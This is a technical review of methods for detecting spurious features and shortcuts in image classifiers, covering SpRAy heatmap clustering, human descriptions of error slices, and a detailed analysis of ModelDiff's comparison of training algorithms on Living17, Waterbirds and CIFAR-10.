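Jain and colleagues also applied the method to seven ImageNet classes with no known bias. The images at the extremes of the first component showed tench (a fish) with and without a person, and cooked and uncooked cauliflower. Here, removing every example with a negative score would have taken out too many, so they used held-out validation images to choose how many to remove. Retraining then improved accuracy on the worse group and changed overall accuracy little, but these results rest on only 50 test images per class.

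### Clustering heatmaps instead

An older approach, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), groups predictions by the parts of the image they depend on. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. SpRAy starts with a heatmap for each image, which divides the model's output among the pixels, and then applies spectral clustering to the heatmaps.

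They tested SpRAy on a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The horse photographs fell into four clusters. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one cluster, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a source tag in a corner of the photograph in the other two. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". For a neural network trained on the same data, SpRAy showed that airplane predictions relied on the padding around the image. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps by hand.

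In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to ImageNet by scoring how well each class's clusters separate. They also tested it on handwritten digits by training ten models, each with 20% of the images of a different digit colored. The clusters separated colored from white images for six digits. For the digit 8, SpRAy did not reveal a problem, even though the model often mistook colored images of other digits for an 8. Well-separated clusters can also be harmless. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good examples, and the third contained images of men's bare torsos, which may be a real shortcut.

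| Method | What it compares | What it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfEmbed | Influences on one model's loss | Errors that depend on the same training examples | Shortcuts behind confident, correct predictions |
| Auto-D3M | TRAK vectors of margins | A large split within a class, and the training examples to remove | Smaller splits along later components |
| SpRAy | Heatmaps from one model | Shortcuts in a particular part of the image, even when predictions are correct | Features spread across the image, and the training examples responsible |

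A model that relies on the tag in the horse photographs classifies tagged horses correctly, so InfEmbed would put them near the origin, while their heatmaps all highlight the corner. But SpRAy split the tagged photographs into two clusters, one for portrait and one for landscape format, probably because the tag appears in different places. Attribution vectors have no coordinates for position, so they could put both clusters in one group. The methods also work well together, since one can group images by the training data that influenced their predictions and then use heatmaps to see which part of the image each group shares.

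A third option is to cluster a network's internal representations. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training encourages networks to discard variation that doesn't matter for the label, such as differences between scanners, so the representations may not show it. Consistent with this, when Anders and colleagues added a small gray patch to a quarter of the airplane images in CIFAR-10, a method that looks for outliers in the network's activations identified the patched images barely better than chance. Influence embeddings computed from the last layer alone may have the same weakness, since x · x′ compares those representations. Using gradients from earlier layers should help.

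### What people conclude from a slice

Someone still has to describe what the images in a good slice have in common, and those descriptions are often wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 60 slices to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector fails. The slices came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of errors, and three students described each one. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the class.

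Of the descriptions they could check, 73% of those for Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for 25% of the slices from the two algorithms, and all three disagreed on 30%.

How well a description fit the slice didn't predict whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms tend to select images the model gets wrong. Suppose a model detects the skis in 160 of 200 photographs of skis on snow, and does equally well on the rest of the class. An algorithm may fill a slice with 20 of the 40 failures. "Skis on snow"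 would then fit every photograph in the slice, but it would be incorrect because the model doesn't fail more often on snow.

This matters whenever people judge a method by how coherent its slices look, as with the CIFAR-10 clusters. It also means Yu and colleagues' density measure can't replace a check on new images. The study was small and didn't include influence embeddings, which define coherence by training data instead of appearance. That definition may produce more accurate descriptions, but Wang and colleagues concede that users still have to work out which feature of the opponents causes the errors.

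One reply is to use slices only as a source of hypotheses. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) proposes collecting all the examples that fit a description, including those the model gets right, before deciding whether the description is correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people counterexamples and having several people discuss a slice. Konforti and colleagues would take the description from the model's own concepts. Their results for Waterbirds show why the obvious name for a slice, "landbirds on water", may be incomplete. Their model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In one slice of errors it had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", which applies almost only to waterbirds in that dataset, so the errors came from the combination of size and background.

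### Confirming a spurious feature

These results suggest a procedure for checking whether a cluster really reflects a spurious feature:

1. Put random members of the cluster next to random images of the same class, including ones that the model classifies correctly. Ignore anything that is equally common in both sets. The training examples with the largest positive and negative attribution scores may provide further clues.
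2. Ask at least two people to name the feature independently, in terms precise enough for someone else to sort new images by it. Collect new images that match the name, without looking at the model's predictions, and compare its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the class.
3. Add the feature to images without it, and remove it from images that have it. Change nothing else, and make a control edit of similar size.
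4. Remove the training examples that have the feature and retrain several times. As a control, retrain without an equal number of random examples of the same class.

The comparison in the second step can be misleading when there are few matching images. If the true accuracy is 70% for both the class and the matching images, comparing 15 matching images with 100 from the class will show a gap of 20 points or more by chance about 6% of the time. With 40 matching images, that falls to about 1%. A shortcut that still gives correct answers may not produce an accuracy gap, so the third step is a better test for it.

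The edits show whether the feature itself changes the prediction. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of such shortcuts, describes the principle as altering one factor while holding the others constant. Removing the source tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding it to an image of a car changed the prediction to "horse", so the tag itself affected the model. A tag is easy to remove, but replacing a background or changing an animal's apparent size can leave traces that also affect the model. A control edit, such as replacing one forest with another, shows how large the effect of those traces is.

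Retraining without the examples that contain the feature shows whether they are responsible. Accuracy may rise or fall. Without the tagged horses, a new model may do worse on tagged test photographs because it has lost a shortcut that worked. Removing landbirds on land, however, should improve accuracy on waterbirds on land. The control matters because removing a fifth of the horse photographs also removes useful information about horses. Anders and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps all the data and adds the artifact to images of the other classes, so that it no longer predicts the label. With either method, the most direct check is to repeat the edits on the new models. If the original model learned its shortcut from the tagged photographs, pasting the tag onto a car should no longer make the new models predict "horse".

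## Comparing two algorithms step by step

Whether models rely on a shortcut, such as the source tag on the horse photographs, depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data. Changing the augmentation or the optimizer can alter which features the models use while leaving accuracy almost the same. ModelDiff looks for such differences by comparing the datamodel embeddings that two algorithms give to the same test examples, so nobody has to guess the feature in advance.

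### What counts as a difference

Shah and colleagues define the goal as finding a distinguishing transformation, a change to the input that shifts the predictions of one algorithm's models and not the other's. Let F be a function that turns one image into another, for example by laying a spider web over it. F is (ε, δ)-distinguishing for algorithm 1 with respect to algorithm 2 if, for some label y,

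E[L₁(F(x), y) − L₁(x, y)] > ε and E[L₂(F(x), y) − L₂(x, y)] < δ

Here L₁(x, y) is the score that a model trained with algorithm 1 gives to label y on image x, and L₂ is the same for algorithm 2. The score can be a margin or, as in the paper's experiments, the predicted probability of y. The averages are over images and the randomness of training, so F has to work on the model class, not just on one network.

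Suppose that adding a web raises the average probability of "spider" from 0.06 to 0.20 under algorithm 1 and from 0.06 to 0.07 under algorithm 2. The effects are 0.14 and 0.01, so the transformation is distinguishing for ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.02. The definition doesn't set values for ε and δ, so it makes sense to choose both before running the test.

The label y is the same for every image, so a web should make models more confident in "spider" even on photographs of bears. This also means the average can hide an effect that is limited to some images. If the web raises the probability by 0.4 on one class out of 20 and has no effect on the others, the average effect is only 0.02. The condition on algorithm 2 is an upper limit, so F also qualifies if it lowers the score under that algorithm.

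Some transformations meet the definition but are uninformative. Adversarial noise is a pattern of pixel changes, usually too faint to see, that an optimizer has tuned to alter a model's output. Shah and colleagues note that for any two algorithms that aren't identical, one could tune such noise to raise the score for "spider" under algorithm 1 without changing it under algorithm 2. But no ordinary photograph contains the pattern and nobody can describe it, so we can't learn from it what the models use in such photographs. An F that replaces every image with some bizarre input on which the two model classes disagree is uninformative for the same reason.

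ModelDiff therefore requires transformations to be informative, meaning that they capture a feature that occurs naturally in the data and is meaningful to a person. Searching for such transformations directly is infeasible, because the number of possible transformations is enormous and there is no formula for whether a feature is meaningful to a person. ModelDiff instead searches for groups of real test images, and a person or another program then works out what the images have in common.

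### The procedure

1. Fit a datamodel for every test example under each algorithm, using the same training set, and divide each vector by its length.
2. For each test example, remove from its algorithm 1 vector the part parallel to its algorithm 2 vector. What remains is the residual datamodel.
3. Run PCA on the residuals of all the test examples. Each component is a training direction that may matter more to algorithm 1 than to algorithm 2.
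4. Check this by measuring how much of the variation in each algorithm's vectors the direction explains.
5. Collect the test examples whose residuals align most with the direction. This group is the distinguishing subpopulation.
6. Name a feature that the group shares.
7. Build a transformation that adds the feature to images, and measure its effect on both algorithms' models.

Repeating the procedure with the two algorithms swapped gives the directions that matter more for algorithm 2. Shah and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout and trained 50,000 models per algorithm on Waterbirds and on CIFAR-10. They trained 120,000 models per algorithm on Living17, which has 88,400 training photographs of 17 kinds of animal.

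The vectors are worth checking before step 2 because they give a quick overall comparison of the algorithms. The cosine between a test example's two vectors measures how much the algorithms rely on the same training examples for that prediction, and a histogram shows these cosines over the whole test set. On CIFAR-10, for example, a network trained with a high learning rate and small batches was more similar to a narrower network trained the same way than to one of the same width trained with a low learning rate and large batches. The remaining steps identify which features are responsible, which the histogram doesn't show.

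### One residual in numbers

If θ₁ and θ₂ are an example's vectors after division by their lengths, and c = θ₁ · θ₂ is their cosine, the residual is

r = θ₁ − cθ₂

Test image a from the first toy example shows a spider on a web. Its weights under algorithm 1 are the same as before, but under algorithm 2 the model's prediction for it depends mostly on the training images with leaves.

| | z1 (web) | z2 (web) | z3 (leaf) | z4 (leaf) |
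|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1, weights | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Algorithm 2, weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Algorithm 1, length 1 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Algorithm 2, length 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Residual of 1 with respect to 2 | 0.73 | 0.60 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Residual of 2 with respect to 1 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The dot product of the original vectors is 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.17, and their lengths are √0.62 and √0.63, so the cosine is 0.27. Subtracting 0.27 times the second normalized vector from the first leaves a residual whose largest entries are for the two web images. The entries for the leaf images are slightly negative because algorithm 2 depends on those images more than algorithm 1 does, not because they hurt the prediction under algorithm 1.

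The two residuals always have the same length, but how much separate information they carry depends on c, because the cosine between them is −c. In this example it is −0.27, so they point in fairly different directions. If the original vectors had a cosine of 0.95, the residuals would point in almost exactly opposite directions, and PCA would find nearly the same directions whichever algorithm came first. Only step 4 could then show which algorithm a direction belongs to.

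Projection can also miss differences between the algorithms. If algorithm 2's weights were all twice as large as algorithm 1's, the residual would be zero, because normalization removes overall strength. The residual would also be zero if every weight had the opposite sign, so that each training image that helps under one algorithm hurts under the other. A whole vector is unlikely to reverse this way, but the histogram of cosines would show it, since c would be −1.

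### What the explained-variance gap measures

A component of the residuals is a direction in which the algorithms' vectors differ, which does not guarantee that changing the training data along it affects the two algorithms differently. Step 4 tests for that with the explained-variance gap. Stack each algorithm's vectors into a matrix, Θ₁ or Θ₂, with one row per test example. For a direction u of length 1, the gap is

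Δ(u) = ‖Θ₁u‖² − ‖Θ₂u‖²

Entry x of Θ₁u is the position of test example x along u, so ‖Θ₁u‖² is the sum of the squared positions. (This equals variance, apart from a constant factor, only if the positions average zero.)

The proposition in Shah and colleagues links this gap to the retraining described in the section on principal components, where example i is included with probability (1 + uᵢ)/2 instead of ½. Since u has length 1, no entry can exceed 1 in size, so these are valid probabilities. For instance, a direction spread evenly over 100 training images would raise each image's probability from 0.5 to 0.55. The sensitivity of a test example along u is the square of the resulting change in its expected output.

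The proof assumes that the linear datamodel is exact. The expected output is then the constant plus the sum of each weight times the probability of including that example, and the constant cancels:

Σᵢ θᵢ(1 + uᵢ)/2 − Σᵢ θᵢ/2 = ½ θ · u

Squaring this gives a sensitivity of ¼(θ · u)². The total sensitivity over all test examples is ¼‖Θ₁u‖² for algorithm 1 and ¼‖Θ₂u‖² for algorithm 2, so the difference is ¼Δ(u). The paper mistakenly omits the factor of ¼, but this doesn't change the sign of the difference or the ranking of the directions, because the factor is the same for both algorithms and every direction.

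A large positive gap therefore means that reweighting the training data along u changes algorithm 1's outputs more than algorithm 2's, measured by total squared change. Squaring removes the sign of each change, so the gap would be zero if the reweighting raised every margin by 0.2 under one algorithm and lowered every margin by 0.2 under the other.

ModelDiff normalizes the vectors, but the proof is about real outputs. Suppose an image's position along u is 1.0 under algorithm 1, where its vector has length 2.0, and 0.4 under algorithm 2, where its vector has length 0.5. The reweighting changes the margin by 0.5 under algorithm 1 and by 0.2 under algorithm 2. After normalization, the positions are 0.5 and 0.8, so the gap for this image is 0.25 − 0.64 = −0.39, which points to algorithm 2. With normalized rows, the gap compares the share of each prediction's dependence that lies along u. This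 is often the better comparison, since one algorithm may produce larger margins overall, but to predict changes in output, one should also compute the gap from the original vectors.

Two algorithms can work differently even when the gap is zero. Suppose the toy example has a second test image, with weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5) under algorithm 1 and (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0) under algorithm 2. These are image a's weights with the algorithms swapped. Both matrices now contain the same two rows in a different order, so the gap is zero for every direction, although the algorithms use different training data for each image. This happens because the gap compares how much the algorithms use a direction over the whole test set. Detecting the difference requires comparing which test images have high positions along the direction under each algorithm.

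A positive gap can also be an artifact of how ModelDiff chooses the directions. With a single test image, the component is the residual itself, which is perpendicular to θ₂ by construction. The gap is then 1 − c², which is positive unless the two vectors are parallel, even if they differ only through estimation noise. With thousands of test images, the bias should be much smaller, but it still tends to increase the gap. Shah and colleagues found that the top 100 components of the residuals explained more variance under the algorithm they came from than under the other one in all three of their comparisons, but some of that difference comes from this bias. Measuring the gap on vectors from a separate set of models would remove the bias.

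### Naming the feature

The distinguishing subpopulation usually comes from a single class, so it can again be compared with random images from that class. It also helps to look at both ends of the component, because its sign is arbitrary and images at the two ends differ between the algorithms in opposite ways. For example, if photographs at one end depend more on webs under algorithm 1, photographs at the other end may depend more on leaves under algorithm 1.

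Shah and colleagues add two aids. One goes back to the training images. For a group G of test images and a training image k, add up the absolute weights under each algorithm and take the difference:

| Σ_{j∈G} |θ₁,ⱼₖ| − Σ_{j∈G} |θ₂,ⱼₖ| |

The training images with the largest differences are those whose influence on the group depends most on the algorithm. The next step is to look at these images and at the test images they influence most under each algorithm. This can help when the test images alone are ambiguous. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the images in one group were too small to pick out a single feature, but the training images, some from other classes, suggested one.

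The researchers call this a heuristic, and it loses information. For image a alone, z1 and z3 both score 0.5 (|0.6 − 0.1| and |0.1 − 0.6|), although z1 matters more under algorithm 1 and z3 under algorithm 2. Leaving out the outer absolute value distinguishes these two cases. The inner absolute values hide whether a training image helps or hurts, so the signs of the original weights are worth checking too.

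The other aid uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text that gives both a position in one shared space, so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. It works as follows:

1. Compute CLIP embeddings for all the images and for a list of candidate captions. Shah and colleagues used about 20,000 common English words.
2. Compute the cosine between every image and every caption.
3. Average each caption's cosines over the whole dataset, and separately over the images that align most with the direction.
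4. Keep the captions for which the second average exceeds the first by the most.

Subtracting the dataset's average removes words that fit every picture, such as "bird" in Waterbirds. It won't remove the class name if the group comes from one class in a dataset with many. For a group of spiders on webs, "spider" could easily score higher than "web". Averaging over images of that class in step 3, instead of the whole dataset, should fix this.

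The words suggest what the images share but don't identify it exactly. For a Waterbirds group that people had described as containing human faces, the top captions included "faces" but also "florists" and "counselors". A list of single words also cannot express a combination such as a small bird on water. And CLIP receives no information about how the two algorithms were trained, so its captions may describe something that the images share but neither algorithm uses.

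### Turning the name into a test

The last step tests the named feature against the definition. Shah and colleagues either paste a patch onto the image or blend a pattern into it, and they vary the patch's size or the pattern's strength. For each version, they measure the average change in the probability of the chosen label over all test images and 500 models per algorithm. If the feature is named correctly, the effect should be larger for the algorithm that the group came from, and the difference should generally grow as the feature becomes more prominent.

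This test doesn't use datamodels, so it is a valuable check on the earlier steps. Errors in the datamodel weights may lead someone to name the wrong feature, but they can't affect whether pasting a web into an image raises the probability of "spider". Someone who already has a hypothesis can also skip the rest of ModelDiff and run only this test. For example, if they suspect that algorithm 1 makes models rely more on texture, they could change the texture of the test images and compare the effects on the two algorithms' models.

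A control edit matters even more here than in a test of a single model, because one algorithm's models may be more sensitive to any edit. Suppose adding the web raises the probability of "spider" by 0.14 under algorithm 1 and 0.01 under algorithm 2, while adding an equally strong pattern of random lines raises it by 0.10 and 0.00. Most of the apparent difference between the algorithms is then a general response to thin lines. Subtracting the control leaves 0.04 and 0.01, which is much weaker evidence that the algorithms respond differently to webs in particular.

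A failed test is harder to interpret, because the name may be wrong or the edit may imitate the real feature poorly. For example, a gray web laid over the whole picture does not look much like a web with a spider in the middle.

### The noise floor

A residual has length √(1 − c²), which shrinks slowly as two vectors become more alike:

| Cosine between the two vectors | Length of the residual |
|---|---|
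| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 |

Even two estimates of the same vector for the same algorithm have a cosine below 1. If the cosine is 0.9, estimation noise alone produces a residual of length 0.44. Any comparison of two algorithms therefore has a noise floor, and a residual is weak evidence of a difference between them unless it is clearly above that floor.

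The Waterbirds vectors from 5,000 and 50,000 models have an average cosine of just over 0.9, which gives some idea of how large the residuals from noise alone would be. If the errors in the two sets are independent and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of models, vectors from two separate sets of 50,000 models would have a cosine of about 0.98 and residuals of length 0.20. For two sets of 5,000, the cosine would be about 0.83 and the residual length 0.56. So 5,000 models may be enough to describe one algorithm but still leave a lot of noise in a comparison of two.

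The noise could be much worse on CIFAR-10. With 100,000 models, the rough calculation in the section on principal components gave a cosine of two-thirds between an estimated vector and the exact one. Two independent estimates would then have a cosine of only (2/3)² = 0.44 with each other, and residuals of length 0.90. That calculation probably overstates the noise, but Shah and colleagues used half as many models for their CIFAR-10 comparison.

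PCA removes part of the problem, because noise that differs from image to image spreads over many directions. However, noise also leaves some of the real features in the residuals, because projecting onto a noisy estimate of a vector removes too little of the true vector. When two independent estimates of the same vector have a cosine of 0.9, about 5% of the residual's squared length lies along the true vector. If the other 95% is scattered over thousands of directions, that 5% could still produce the largest components. The images at the ends of those components would look convincingly alike, but they would share a feature that both algorithms use equally.

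The L1 penalty can also create apparent differences between the algorithms. Its strength λ differs between targets and algorithms, and will tend to be higher where training is noisier. Suppose a training image has a true weight of 0.05 under both algorithms. If the penalty pulls weights towards zero by 0.03 under algorithm 1 and by 0.06 under algorithm 2, the estimates are 0.02 and 0, and algorithm 2 appears not to use the image.

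Something similar has happened with crosscoders, another way of comparing models. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for the internal activations of two models, such as a language model before and after chat training. According to the post *what we learned trying to diff base and chat models and why*, crosscoders produced features that seemed to exist only in the chat model but were artifacts of the method. Replacing the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest activations resolved the problem. This is a good reason to test datamodels for the same fault, though it doesn't show that they have it.

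### Comparing an algorithm with itself

The natural control is to run the whole procedure on two sets of models from the same algorithm:

1. Split each algorithm's models into two halves, and fit the vectors separately on each half, including the choice of λ.
2. Run ModelDiff on the two halves of algorithm 1, then on the two halves of algorithm 2. Record the lengths of the residuals, the variance of each component and the explained-variance gaps.
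3. Run ModelDiff on one half of algorithm 1 against one half of algorithm 2, so that every comparison uses the same number of models.
4. Keep only components whose variance and gap are clearly larger than the largest in either self-comparison.
5. Measure the gaps of the remaining components again on the two halves that step 3 did not use.

The halves also make it possible to correct the cosines. If the errors are independent, the cosine between the exact vectors is approximately

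c₁₂ / √(c₁₁ c₂₂)

where c₁₂ is the measured cosine between the algorithms, and c₁₁ and c₂₂ are the cosines between the two halves of each algorithm. Suppose these are 0.72, 0.9 and 0.8. The corrected cosine is 0.85, and the residual length falls from 0.69 to 0.53. A good part of the apparent difference was noise, although a real one remains. For images with a very low c₁₁ or c₂₂, the correction becomes unstable and it's better to leave them out.

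The control can also cover the naming step. One could mix groups from the self-comparisons with groups from the real comparison and ask people to name them without telling them which comparison each group came from. If people find equally clear features in both kinds of group, then finding a clear feature is not evidence that the algorithms differ.

Shah and colleagues don't report a self-comparison. Their final test with edited images largely compensates for this, because a component made of noise should rarely lead to a transformation that works on one algorithm and not the other. But it covers only the features that someone tests. The number of distinguishing directions, the sizes of their gaps and any group that nobody turns into a transformation still depend on the vectors.

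The control matters most when the two algorithms are similar. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influences models consistently across scale, so comparing a small network with a larger version of it may yield residuals that are mostly noise.

### What the two algorithms must have in common

Both algorithms have to use the same training set. They can differ in augmentation, since a cropped or flipped copy still belongs to the original image's coordinate. They can also differ in pre-training, but if one algorithm starts from a network trained on ImageNet and then trains on Waterbirds, the vectors have coordinates only for the Waterbirds images. Comparing the vectors can show that the pre-trained models depend on different Waterbirds images, but not which ImageNet photographs caused the difference.

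The models can be of different kinds. Shah and colleagues mention a neural network and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote). But the output, such as the correct-class margin, has to mean the same thing for both, and the subsampling fraction should be the same.

The estimator should also be the same for both algorithms. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared attribution methods for language models that work from gradients, internal states or surface similarity. Agreement between these families was low and varied with the task, but was stable across models. Using TRAK for one algorithm and datamodels for the other could therefore produce large residuals that reflect the estimators rather than the algorithms. When comparing a neural network with a random forest, TRAK cannot be used for both because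 a forest has no gradients, so retraining on subsets is the obvious choice.

Finally, both algorithms need enough models, because errors in either set of vectors distort the comparison. Suppose the two algorithms are identical, algorithm 1's vectors are exact, and algorithm 2's have a cosine of 0.9 with the exact ones. After normalization, algorithm 2's positions along any real feature are about 10% too small, so the feature explains about 19% less variance under algorithm 2, and algorithm 1 wrongly appears to rely on it more. Even with equal numbers of models, one algorithm's vectors may be noisier because its results vary more from run to run. If the self-comparisons show this, the noisier algorithm should get more models.

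## What three comparisons found, and what other methods would have shown

Shah and colleagues tried ModelDiff on three common decisions in training an image classifier: whether to augment the training images, whether to start from a pre-trained network, and which learning rate and batch size to use. For each decision, they compared two algorithms, identified two features by looking at the images ModelDiff selected, and added each feature to the test images to measure its effect.

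| | Augmentation | Pre-training | Gradient noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Living17 | Waterbirds | CIFAR-10 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-9 |
| Models per algorithm | 120,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Algorithm 1 and its accuracy | Random crops and flips, 89.2% | Pre-trained on ImageNet, 89.1% | High noise, 93.3% |
| Algorithm 2 and its accuracy | No augmentation, 81.9% | Trained from scratch, 63.6% | Low noise, 89.5% |

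The paper's main text gives 63.9% for the Waterbirds models trained from scratch. The appendix gives 63.6% for those models and lists 63.9% as the pre-trained models' accuracy on the worst group, so the main text probably contains a copying error.

All the effects below are changes in the average probability of one label, in percentage points.

### Augmentation: spider webs and polka dots

One algorithm crops a random part of each Living17 photograph, enlarges it to full size and sometimes flips it. The other uses the photographs unchanged. The second component of the residuals led to a group of spider photographs that all had a web in the background, unlike many randomly chosen spider photographs. The training images whose influence on this group differed most between the algorithms also contained web-like patterns. The fifth component led to salamanders with yellow and black polka dots.

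Laying a web over the test images at 30% opacity raised the probability of "spider" by 11 points in models trained with augmentation and by 1 point in models trained without it. Yellow dots at the same opacity raised the probability of "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points without. With 17 classes, each label's average probability probably starts at about 6%, so the web nearly tripled the probability of "spider" with augmentation. The gap between the two algorithms widened as the patterns became more opaque.

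A further experiment links the effect to cropping in particular. The usual setting allows a crop to cover as little as 8% of the photograph. Shah and colleagues trained models with different minimum sizes, and the models became more sensitive to both patterns as the minimum fell from 100%, which means no random cropping, to 8%. (A caption in the appendix has this the other way round, but that would contradict the main result.)

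A plausible reason is that a small crop of a spider photograph may contain only the web but keep the label "spider", which would teach models to recognize the class by the web alone. Shah and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One could test it by allowing only crops that include the spider and checking whether the sensitivity to webs disappears.

Augmentation also raised accuracy by 7 points, so someone who chose between the algorithms by accuracy would pick the one whose models depend more on webs and would see no sign of the problem.

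### Pre-training: yellow birds and human faces

On Waterbirds, one algorithm adjusts all layers of a network already trained on ImageNet, while the other starts from random parameters. ModelDiff selected a group of landbird images with yellow birds or objects, and another with human faces in the background.

A yellow square 40 pixels wide raised the probability of "landbird" by 12 points for models trained from scratch and lowered it slightly for pre-trained ones. Pasting a face into the background raised that probability by up to 4 points for pre-trained models and had no clear effect on models trained from scratch. Pre-training seems to remove one shortcut and add another. A general sensitivity to patches can't explain both results, because each algorithm's models responded more to a different patch. Pre-trained ResNet-18s responded much like the pre-trained ResNet-50s, so the pattern isn't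 specific to one network size.

The source of the link between faces and landbirds is less clear. Shah and colleagues relate it to earlier findings that spurious correlations in pre-training data can carry over to a new task. But they also found that Waterbirds training images with faces in the background strongly influenced these predictions, and only in pre-trained models. So the correlation itself may come from Waterbirds, with pre-training contributing only the ability to recognize faces. The datamodels can't be used to check this because they have no coordinates for ImageNet photographs. The roughly 300 faces used in the test also came from ImageNet's validation photographs, which may favor models pre-trained on ImageNet, so faces from another source would make a fairer test.

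The models trained from scratch are also very weak, scoring 5.7% on the worst group and 63.6% on average. Always answering "landbird" would probably give a higher average, since 77% of the training images are landbirds. This comparison is therefore better evidence of what pre-training adds to a failing classifier than of how to choose between two good ones.

### Gradient noise: black-and-white patches and rectangles

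Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a network using the gradient on a random batch of training images. This gradient varies from batch to batch, which makes the updates noisy. Smaller batches and a higher learning rate increase this noise. The high-noise algorithm used batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1, halved every 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The low-noise algorithm used batches of 1,024 and a constant rate of 0.02.

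Both features came from the residuals of the low-noise algorithm. The first component of these residuals led to black-and-white dogs, and the second to trucks seen from the front, with a rectangular cabin and cargo area. A black-and-white patch 6 pixels wide raised the probability of "dog" by 14 points with low noise and 9 points with high noise. An 8-pixel pattern of two high-contrast rectangles raised the probability of "truck" by 7 points with low noise and 2 points with high noise.

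The dog result is the weakest of the six because a rise of 9 points with high noise is not negligible. Both algorithms seem to use the black-and-white texture, though one seems to use it somewhat more. The rectangles fit the definition of a distinguishing transformation better.

Shah and colleagues point out that such simple patterns fit a theory by Yuanzhi Li, Colin Wei and Tengyu Ma, in which the learning rate affects how much models memorize patterns that are easy to fit but generalize badly. But the comparison changed the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size together, so it can't show which of them matters. Another caption in the appendix contradicts the text on this point by describing the models trained with more noise as more sensitive.

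### Conflicting figures for the same effects

The paper reports several effects differently in different places. Each pair in the table gives the effect first for the algorithm that relies more on the feature, then for the other.

| Feature and label | Edit described in main text | Main text | Figure caption | Introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, "spider" | 30% opacity | 11 and 1 | 13 and 1 | 15 and 1 |
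| Polka dots, "salamander" | 30% opacity | 14 and 2 | 14 and 2 | Not given |
| Yellow, "landbird" | 40-pixel square | 12 and a decrease | 9 and −2 | 12 and −4 |
| Face, "landbird" | Size not given | Up to 4 and no clear effect | 3 and 0 | 4 and −1 |
| Black and white, "dog" | 6-pixel patch | 14 and 9 | 11 and 8 | Not given |
| Rectangles, "truck" | 8-pixel patch | 7 and 2 | 5.5 and 1.5 | 7 and 2 |

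Some of this may be due to different strengths of the same edit, since the captions and introduction mostly don't state the strength. The main text usually does, and this report uses its figures, as given in the November 2022 preprint. Shah and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. The abstract of that version lists the same three comparisons without effect sizes.

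Every effect has the same direction in all three places. Only the dog result differs substantially, with a gap between the algorithms of 5 points in the text but 3 in the caption.

### How far to trust the six features

The edits are good evidence that these six features affect the two algorithms differently. They are much weaker evidence about how well ModelDiff works in general, because the paper doesn't report how often a feature named from a component fails the test. Shah and colleagues show images for 17 components, taken from the top four or five of each set, and report testing features from six. They don't say whether they tried to name and test features from the other 11. If they did and all 11 failed, the success rate would be 35%.

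People also chose the features by eye. Software could make this step easier to repeat. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2024) defines the task of describing in words how two sets of images differ. One set could be the distinguishing subpopulation and the other a random sample from the same class. Sentences could also express combinations that the single words from CLIP can't.

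None of the three comparisons has a known right answer, so they can't show what ModelDiff misses. A test with a planted difference could. For example, one could put a small gray square in the same corner of most training photographs of one class, then train one algorithm on whole photographs and the other on central crops without the corners. Both would have the same training set, as ModelDiff requires, but only the first algorithm's models could use the square. ModelDiff would clearly have failed if none of the top components led to the marked photographs. Repeating the test with the square in fewer and fewer photographs would show how common a feature has to be before ModelDiff can find it.

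The edits also lack some controls. In the Living17 study, models trained with augmentation were more sensitive to both patterns, and in the CIFAR-10 study, low-noise models were more sensitive to both patches. It would be useful to measure how much the dots change the probability of "spider" and how much the web changes the probability of "salamander".

Differences in accuracy complicate the results too. The two algorithms' accuracy differs by 7.3 points on Living17, 25.5 on Waterbirds and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the low-noise models might be more sensitive because they are less accurate. Lower accuracy can't fully explain all three studies, because on Living17 the more accurate models were the more sensitive ones. A simple check would be to stop training the more accurate algorithm early, so that both reach the same accuracy.

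### Differences behind identical predictions

Shah and colleagues checked whether looking at the test images that two algorithms label differently would be enough to find the differences in the features they use. They found each algorithm's most common prediction for every test image and removed the images for which the two predictions differed. They then ran ModelDiff again and measured the cosine between each original direction and its new version.

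| Direction | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|
| Spider web | 0.999 |
| Polka dots | 0.998 |
| Yellow color | 0.977 |
| Human face | 0.740 |
| Black-and-white texture | 0.998 |
| Rectangular shape | 0.999 |

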